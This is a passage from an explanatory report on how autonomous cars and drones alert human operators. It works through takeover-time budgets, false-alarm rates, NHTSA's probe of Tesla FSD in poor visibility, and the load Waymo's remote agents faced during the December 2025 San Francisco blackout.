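| The driver regains awareness and starts to brake | 2.7 s | 81 m |
| Total | 5.0 s | 150 m |

The car then needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from a speed v with a deceleration a. This is 64 metres if the driver brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared, which brings the total to 214 metres. If the stationary vehicle is only 200 metres away when the dust appears, the car hits it at about 14 metres per second.

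A slow monitor may not alert the driver until the car has covered all the distance available to respond. For example, a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 480 metres while a window test took 16 seconds to collect its images.

If the driver needs t seconds to start braking, the alert has to come at least

t + v/(2a)

seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed. For a driver who needs 2.7 seconds, that is 4.8 seconds. The table gives the speed at impact, in metres a second, for alerts that come earlier or later than this.

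| Time left when the alert comes | Driver brakes after 1.5 s | After 2.7 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 s | 16 | 28 | 30 |
| 4 s | Stops in time | 19 | 30 |
| 5 s | Stops in time | Stops in time | 30 |
| 7 s | Stops in time | Stops in time | 8 |
| 8 s | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An alert two seconds before impact barely helps even a driver who reacts quickly. Steering around the obstacle may take less distance than stopping, but the driver first has to know that the next lane is free.

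The car can gain time by slowing down as soon as it issues the alert. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared until the driver takes over, the distance from the alert to a standstill falls from 145 to 117 metres for a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to do so, and by more, from 214 to 154 metres, for one who needs 5 seconds. A drone can gain far more time by hovering. If nothing is moving towards it, the pilot has until the battery runs low.

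### The investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, gives drivers this much time. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. It perceives the road only through cameras, and a "degradation detection system" is supposed to detect when their view is no longer good enough.

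The first stage of the investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes and ended in March 2026 with nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers described further crashes in similar surroundings, with late or missing alerts, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

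The driving software and the warning system use the same cameras, so glare or dust can disable both at once. A second kind of sensor might have exposed this common-mode failure.

Tesla introduced the degradation detection system in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened the second stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, it said that its concerns applied to both the original and updated systems. It also added six recent incidents for review.

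The nine crashes do not show how often the warnings fail, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times they worked. NHTSA also believes that such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in the company's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for almost the same intervals as those in the time budget. The table summarises the relevant questions from its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

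| Part of the time budget | What NHTSA asked for |
|---|---|
| Recognition | The time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it |
| Decision | The time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage |
| Alert | The time from first detection until any alert to the driver |
| Handover | The time from the alert until the system disengages, and any braking or steering by then |
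| Driver's response | Research on how fast drivers react when they have to intervene |
| Outcome | For each crash, the time from the last visibility alert until the impact |

The decision and alert intervals both start at recognition, so adding them would count some of the time twice. The last question matters most for judging the nine crashes, because its answer, combined with the car's speed, would show whether an ordinary driver could have stopped.

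NHTSA also counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. A crash therefore still counts if FSD hands control to the driver two seconds before impact.

### Tesla's position and its proposed remedy

Tesla holds the driver responsible at all times. In its owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, the company warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. It adds that it is not safe to stop supervising just because the driver-monitoring system, which checks whether the driver is paying attention, has given no warning.

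A driver can usually see fog or a low sun through the windscreen without an alert, but cannot see what the cameras see or tell how dense fog must be before the software starts to miss cars. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene.

Tesla's advertising makes that misunderstanding more likely. NHTSA asked the company to justify 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Topka (2025), who directs the regulator's defects office, had already emailed Tesla to object to a function that seemed to promote FSD to drowsy drivers, who are the least able to supervise it.

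On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked which cars have it and whether it would have helped in each crash. Even if the claim is right, it does not cover thick fog or dust, which hide the obstacle itself from the camera.

Radar could help in such conditions, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued against it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone. He said no such radar existed at the time, and ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, but Electrek guesses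 from the title that it will show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss.

The time intervals may never become public either. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the regulator to keep the company's earlier answers on reduced visibility secret permanently, because competitors could profit from them.

In August 2026 NHTSA gave Tesla six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of its 24 questions. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the eight included requests for the details of each crash and the list of driver alerts. The deadline for the question about the system's time intervals remained 12 August. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

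### How long people take to resume control

The human part of the budget varies more than any other. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that average takeover times in many experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 21 metres in the shortest of these times, 594 in the longest and 82 in the overall average. Drivers generally took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were busy with something else, especially a mentally demanding task. Times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, where researchers do much of this work.

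An alert timed for the average driver comes too late for slower ones. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. The average is then 2.7 seconds, but one driver in 20 needs more than 4.8 seconds and one in 100 needs more than 6.3. For 99 drivers in 100 to stop in time from 30 metres a second, the alert has to come 8.5 seconds before the obstacle, rather than the 4.8 seconds calculated from the average takeover time.

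A driver can grab the wheel within a second and still swerve into an occupied lane. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites evidence that safety depends not only on speed but also on how busy the driver's eyes and mind are and how well the driver understands the situation. Besides takeover time, researchers therefore measure how hard the driver brakes and steers, how much room the car leaves around the obstacle and how close it comes to a collision. In an early simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse.

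Newer experiments try to explain such differences. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) combines three traffic densities with three side tasks, and separates reaction time from takeover quality, which drivers judge themselves and researchers also measure. The two assessments of quality can differ because a driver may feel that a takeover went well without having noticed the car in the next lane.

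Most of this research measures response time from an explicit request to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* points out that in everyday driving with systems that need constant supervision, many drivers intervene without such a request, so it measures the driver's first action relative to the moment the system disengages. This is closer to the Tesla crashes in which the driver had to notice the danger without an alert.

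Such drivers may be slowest to respond in the same conditions that make the cameras fail. The same study cites a review that found people respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving. In the most promising models, the driver accumulates evidence of danger and responds once it reaches a threshold, much as CUSUM adds up unusual scores. In fog, a stopped car's outline becomes clear only at the last moment, so the driver's evidence also builds up late.

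### Why long passive monitoring makes it harder

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A supervising driver has a similar job and may also be tempted to look at a phone.

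The more reliable the system, the less often the driver has to intervene. If a car needs help once every 10,000 kilometres, a driver at motorway speed supervises it for about 93 hours between interventions. If the car becomes 25 times more reliable, the interval grows to about 2,300 hours. The driver then has almost no practice at taking over and good reason to expect that nothing will happen.

In the release notes published in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims an improvement of about this size, a 25-fold better rate of critical interventions. According to the notes, v15 also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles. Fewer failures should mean fewer crashes, but the driver may be less attentive when a failure does occur, and would then need an earlier alert.

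Laboratory studies rarely reproduce this state of mind. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), volunteers at Delft University of Technology did a memory task in a simulated car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. Each person received nine requests to take over, each at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. The memory task kept their minds off the road and the random timing stopped them from counting down, but they knew that a request would come within a minute. A driver who has supervised an uneventful motorway journey for an hour has no such expectation, so experiments of this kind probably underestimate that driver's takeover time.

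### What an alert should contain

A person who takes over needs to know what has changed, what the system can no longer do, what it is doing now and what they should do next. The table gives examples for a car and a drone.

| Content | Car driver | Drone pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed | Dust ahead | Thick fog |
| What the system can no longer do | Cannot detect stopped cars in time | Cannot detect people or vehicles |
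| What it is doing now | Slowing to 60 km/h | Hovering at 40 metres |
| What the person must do | Take the wheel and be ready to brake | Do not descend until the view clears |

A driver reading four words a second would need about five seconds to read the four messages, and the car would cover 150 metres in that time. In an emergency, the required action therefore has to come first, as a sound and one or two words such as "Brake now". The explanation can follow once the driver has control, or come earlier if the system has recognised the problem in good time.

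Without the third item, a driver who wrongly thinks the car is already braking may wait, and one who wrongly thinks it has stopped steering may wrench the wheel. Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert, judging by its name alone, covers only the second item, and vaguely, so the driver can't tell from it whether the car will slow down or whether to take over at once.

An alert should also name a cause only when the system can identify it. If it reports fog when the real problem is condensation on the lens, the pilot may climb unnecessarily. "Camera view poor" is less informative but correct in both cases. Naming a known cause is useful because a driver can pull over and clean a lens but can only slow down for fog. Tesla's cars make part of this distinction by showing a separate touchscreen alert when something blocks a camera, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

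### Single alarms, staged warnings and confidence displays

A single alarm is easy to understand, but it must attract the driver's attention, indicate the problem and prompt an action within the last few seconds. It also needs a high threshold, because people learn to ignore an alarm that is often false.

A staged warning starts with a mild notice and becomes more urgent if conditions get worse. The time this gains depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose fog steadily cuts visibility from 300 to 50 metres over 40 seconds. If the notice comes at 150 metres and the alarm at 50, the driver has 16 seconds, or 480 metres at 30 metres a second, to look up and take hold of the wheel before the alarm sounds.

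If the car drives straight into a wall of dust, the notice and the alarm come almost together. By the earlier CUSUM figures, for a sudden change of one standard deviation at 10 frames a second, a notice with the threshold h at 8 would come only 0.4 seconds before an alarm with h at 10. The notice would also be false about every half hour, compared with every four hours for the alarm. Staging is therefore a poor defence against sudden changes, and the car has to start slowing by itself when one occurs.

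A continuous display shows the driver how well the system is coping. The best-known evidence for it is a 2013 study in which Helldin, Falkman and colleagues put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. Some of them saw a constantly updated indication of the car's ability to drive. Those drivers took control faster when they had to, although they had spent less time looking at the road. The display helped them time their attention well, but it also encouraged them to rely on it. If it had shown high confidence just before a failure, they might have done worse than drivers who had no display.

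A detector's own confidence scores can mislead drivers in this way, so a display should also use a monitor that developers have tested in fog, snow and glare.

FSD's latest version instead shows a live picture of the surroundings and the car's planned actions. Another car that the software missed would presumably not appear in the picture, and an attentive driver could notice. But to compare the screen with the road, the driver would have to look away from the road just when visibility is poor. NHTSA has asked Tesla to recreate what the screen showed immediately before each crash, which could reveal whether drivers had any such clue.

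The form of an alert matters as much as its timing. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers notice a silent alert only if they are looking at the screen, so the change could add seconds to the human part of the budget. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. It has also asked for separate counts of alerts that were visual, alerts that also had a sound, and alerts that the system recorded without showing the driver anything.

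### Knowing which mode is active

The system can sometimes handle a change without help, for instance by replacing its ordinary detector with one specialized for fog. Whether to alert the operator then depends on whether the operator would do anything differently. A drone near the edge of a fog bank may switch models more than once a minute even with two thresholds, and sending a message for every switch would produce over 80 an hour. If both models detect people at the same range, an entry in the flight log and a small permanent indicator are enough.

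A successful switch can still change what the operator has to do. Suppose the ordinary detector finds people at 100 metres and the fog specialist at 40. The specialist may be the best model available, but a pilot who still counts on 100 metres will fly too fast. The system should report the new limit ("people detected to 40 metres only") rather than the model's name, which would mean little to the pilot. Ideally, it should also reduce the maximum speed to match. Any switch to the fallback also needs an alert, because it changes who is in control or what the vehicle is about to do.

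People can make serious mistakes when they are wrong about which mode is active. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One leading explanation is that the pilots set "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot, working as designed, was in a mode where "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, several times too fast.

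Since September 2026, Tesla's FSD has been able to switch itself on while a person is driving, which makes the active mode harder to predict. It may do so if a collision is imminent and braking alone may not prevent it, or if the driver seems distracted or appears to have turned FSD off by accident. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) reports that the accelerator then stops responding and light braking does not cancel the manoeuvre. The driver has to steer firmly to regain control. Otherwise, a chime signals the return of control after the danger has passed.

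Taking over from the driver may prevent crashes that a warning could not, because the car does not have to wait for the driver to react. An owner's video shows the feature acting before the car hit a kerb, though one successful case is little evidence of how it performs overall. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) notes that Tesla has not published how often it expects the feature to intervene or how it will handle false positives.

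The risk is in the seconds around each change of control. A driver who switches FSD off on purpose because of fog could find it back on if the software wrongly treats this as accidental. Someone who brakes lightly and feels no effect may think the brakes have failed. After the manoeuvre, a driver who misses the chime may believe the car is still steering. A clear signal when the manoeuvre starts would help with the first two cases. For the third, the car could keep steering until it detects a firm grip on the wheel, and slow to a stop if it detects none.

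## False alarms and the load on operators

A timely alert still fails if the operator no longer believes it. How much an operator should believe an alert depends on how good the detector is and how rare the event is.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a drone's monitor tests successive windows of images, and a harmful shift begins in one window in 1,000. The monitor catches 95 percent of these shifts and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal windows. In 100,000 windows, it catches 95 of the 100 shifts and raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 normal windows. About 9 percent of its 1,094 alerts are real.

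If π is the share of windows in which a shift begins, h the share of shifts that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = h · π / (h · π + f · (1 − π)).

Catching every shift would raise the share of real alerts only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. To make half of the alerts real, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent, which sequential tests can do only by taking longer to detect shifts. If shifts were more common, occurring in one window in ten, 91 percent of the original monitor's alerts would be real.

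In this example, the absence of an alert is far more reliable than an alert. Only five of the 98,906 windows without an alert contain a shift, or about one in 20,000.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If an independent test with the same error rates checks every alert, 90 percent of the remaining alerts are real, and the two tests together still catch 90 percent of the shifts. MOCHA, the vehicle-camera system, uses its vision-language model as the second check. Two tests of the same images are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller.

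### Setting the threshold from the costs

A detector with many false alarms can still be the right choice if a miss is expensive. Let C(miss) be the extra cost of missing a shift, C(false) the cost of a false alarm, and p the chance that the current window contains a shift, given its score. An alert is worthwhile when

p · C(miss) > (1 − p) · C(false),

which is the same as

p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss)).

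If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should alert the pilot whenever p exceeds about 1 percent. The table shows the results of the best threshold for three such ratios. It assumes that one window in 1,000 contains a shift and that normal and shifted scores follow bell curves of equal width, fitted to the error rates above.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Shifts caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are real |
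|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.08% | 49% |
| 100 | 92% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 2.4% | 4% |

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Making a drone hover for ten seconds uses a little battery, while making a car brake hard on a motorway could cause a crash. The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but a false alarm may change how the operator responds to the next alert, in which case the hundredth does more harm than the first.

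### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning system gives an alert, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while the system is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge and pressing a key when the reading left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no help, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed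 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

Students whose alert gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a true alert. Those with the perfect alert took 0.41 seconds, and those with no alert took 0.91 seconds to respond to a failure. The alert with false alarms therefore made students slower than having no alert, even though it caught every failure. Students with that alert still agreed with 93 percent of the true alerts, so they had not begun to ignore them. They probably lost the time by checking the gauge before pressing the key. The students whose alert missed failures responded to its few true alerts in 0.37 seconds.

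Misses reduced reliance, as the theory predicts. Students who expected misses kept checking the gauge, and their tracking error averaged 182, compared with about 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alert or no alert. But false alarms also reduced reliance. Tracking error in the false-alarm group averaged 243, even though the researchers measured it before any failure or false alarm in each trial. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to distrust the whole system.

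In that experiment, one faulty alert never missed a failure and the other never gave a false alarm. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, reports an experiment with alerts that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before most images they saw a red cue, meaning the digit was probably there, or a green one, meaning it probably was not. The students' compliance with red cues did not depend on how often green cues were right, but their reliance on green cues did depend on how often red cues were right. When only 75 percent of the red cues were right, students gave the green cues no weight, even though 90 percent of the green cues were right.

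A drone pilot annoyed by false alarms might watch the video constantly. Most of that effort would be wasted, because when the drone raises no alarm, it is correct in all but one window in 20,000. In every group, the students' distrust also made them less accurate at finding the digit than if they had simply followed the cues.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task like flying while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with them less but did better at the flying task, whereas false alarms had made Dixon and colleagues' students worse at theirs. Perhaps the pilots stopped checking the alerts and used the attention for flying.

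These were short experiments with students, and events were far more common than in real monitoring. Half the trials in both the gauge and digit experiments contained an event. Even in the group with false alarms, 56 percent of the gauge alerts were real, compared with 9 percent of the drone's.

### Alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have worked with unreliable alerts for decades. Their software warns them when two aircraft may come too close or when one is too low. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai studied how long such alerts lasted in the United States and whether controllers responded to them. For aircraft en route between airports, they estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of altitude warnings were nuisances.

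*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined whether controllers who get more false alerts miss more of the true ones. It used radar records of 497 conflict alerts from five control centres, and 47 percent of these alerts were false. The centres with higher rates of false alerts had no more missed or late responses to true alerts, and no more cases in which aircraft came too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

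This is the best evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect, because it comes from professionals doing their normal work. A comparison of five centres could still miss a moderate effect. The controllers also had a radar picture, so they could judge the danger themselves. A drone pilot whose only view comes from a camera in fog cannot check an alert that way.

False-alert rates can be far higher than 47 percent. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts that a system for West African upper airspace issued over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, so a controller there could work for months without seeing a real one.

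### Alarms that show how likely they are

An ordinary alarm has two states, on and off, so it sounds the same whether the chance of a real event is 2 percent or 90 percent. A likelihood alarm has several levels, so the operator can respond quickly to a probable event and check a doubtful one later. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz used colours or spoken words to show the likelihood while people did a tracking task. They found that such displays can help people divide their attention and need not add to their mental load. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a likelihood alarm with a two-state alarm. People trusted the likelihood alarm more, complied with it more often and did better at both of their tasks.

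The cost table shows how graded alerts could work for the drone. Suppose the monitor gives a red alert above the strictest of the three thresholds and an amber alert between the strictest and the loosest. About 49 percent of the red alerts would be real, but fewer than 1 percent of the amber ones. The pilot would have good reason to take red alerts seriously and ignore amber ones, yet 18 percent of all shifts would produce only an amber alert. The software should therefore respond to amber alerts without the pilot, for example by slowing the drone and collecting more images.

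AI systems can also report doubt about a single answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still followed some of the wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

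A drift alert does not show the operator which detections are wrong. A stated detection range, such as the fog specialist's 40 metres, is easier to act on if developers have measured it in similar conditions.

### One team for many vehicles

A company that operates many vehicles usually shares a small team of operators among them. The average number of operators kept busy is

vehicles × requests per vehicle per minute × minutes per request.

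If each request takes an operator half a minute, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles keeps about 1.7 operators busy when each vehicle sends one request every 300 minutes, and 50 when each sends one every 10 minutes.

False alarms alone can create a heavy load for operators. If each of 1,000 drones tests a window of data every 16 seconds with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the fleet produces about 37 false alarms a minute. If each takes half a minute to handle, they would occupy about 19 operators. A pilot flying one drone would get a false alarm about every 27 minutes and could tolerate that, but the same rate is too high for a fleet.

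The average also understates how many operators a fleet needs, because requests come in clusters. In the case that keeps 1.7 operators busy, vehicles would wait an average of 68 seconds with two operators and about 7 seconds with three, according to the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and handling times.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer requests from the cars, whose software can reject their advice, but they do not watch or drive the cars. If each request took half a minute, 70 agents could handle at most one request per car every 21 minutes. The actual rate is not public, as all seven companies questioned by US Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose how often agents help their cars, according to his office's report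 *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the software first sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car can proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In a filing with a state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that the first signals failed at about noon and caused no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal. The agents fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers. The sun was also setting around then, which may have made unlit signals harder to recognise, though Waymo attributes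 the surge to the scale of the blackout and to its software's caution.

Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

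The backlog also affected the people trying to clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

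Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

The city's records support him on the timing. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic when they reached the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, and dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 pm. According to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a city hearing, Waymo's defence was that it wanted passengers to finish their trips and had found the utility's estimates for restoring power too optimistic. But most incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A suspension takes hours to clear the streets, so a company has to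 decide on it before the queue becomes long.

### A common cause

A team large enough to handle unrelated requests can be far too small when many cars need help for the same reason. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 cars sends a request every 300 minutes. If their problems were independent, more than eight cars would need help at once only about 0.006 percent of the time, so eight operators would seem to be enough. But if a blackout made every car send a request every 10 minutes, the fleet would need about 50 operators. This is a common-mode failure, like fog that blinds several sensors, but here the shared cause overloads the operators.

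The wait then grows much faster than the staff shortage. Suppose each car drives for 10 minutes between requests. With 40 operators, about 160 of the 1,000 cars are waiting at any moment, and each waits two minutes. With 20 operators, 580 are waiting, and each waits 14.5 minutes. Cars that wait in traffic also block others, which can lead to more requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make such delays spiral.

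Waymo introduced its confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. A needless request does little harm when an agent is free, but in a backlog it delays every car behind it in the queue. The best threshold for requesting help therefore depends on the size of the fleet and the length of the queue.

### Remedies and their risks

One way to reduce the load on operators is to group requests that have the same cause. A supervisor would see one alert that 200 cars are at dark traffic signals in the same district, instead of 200 separate requests. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Grouping can hide a car with a different problem, such as a fire hose lying across its dark intersection, so the software should separately list any car whose data do not fit the group.

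A supervisor can then make one decision for the whole fleet. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and its director of product management told the city hearing that cars there no longer need to contact an agent at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). California has also adopted a rule that depends on fleet-wide decisions. When emergency officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, Automotive Fleet reports.

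One wrong fleet-wide decision affects every car. If proceeding without confirmation were unsafe at one dark signal in 1,000, then 7,000 crossings would include about seven unsafe ones, with no agent to catch them. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information, although the companies maintain that their software ignores dangerous advice. A fleet-wide instruction should therefore cover a limited area, expire after a set time and leave each car able to stop for a hazard it detects.

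Operators can also answer the most dangerous requests first, helping a car in front of an ambulance before one at a quiet kerb. Smith adds that robotaxis were blocking one another in San Francisco, so the order in which operators free them matters. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system, but declined to disclose its ratio of agents to cars or when it would add capacity. Ranking requests by danger could fail if the car estimates the danger with the same perception model that needs help. Low-priority cars could also wait indefinitely unless their priority rises with time.

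All these measures work better if a waiting vehicle is out of the way. A car can pull over before it requests help, and a drone can hover or land. But a safe place may be hard to find when hundreds of cars need one at once, and waiting uses energy. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos were stuck in holiday gridlock, some until their batteries ran out, according to *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026). In the example with 20 operators, a hovering drone with ten minutes of battery left would have to land before anyone answered.

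Sending out fewer vehicles when trouble is likely reduces the load on operators. Waymo sent out fewer vehicles before a storm on 18 November 2026 and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still blocked traffic on flooded San Francisco streets. Each new problem that affects many cars at once needs its own instruction, because a message about dark traffic signals does not help a car in deep water.

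Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want to require extra permits for companies whose fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. As summarized in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, California's new rules do not go that far, but they let the state limit a company's fleet size, or the weather in which its cars may drive, when public safety requires it.
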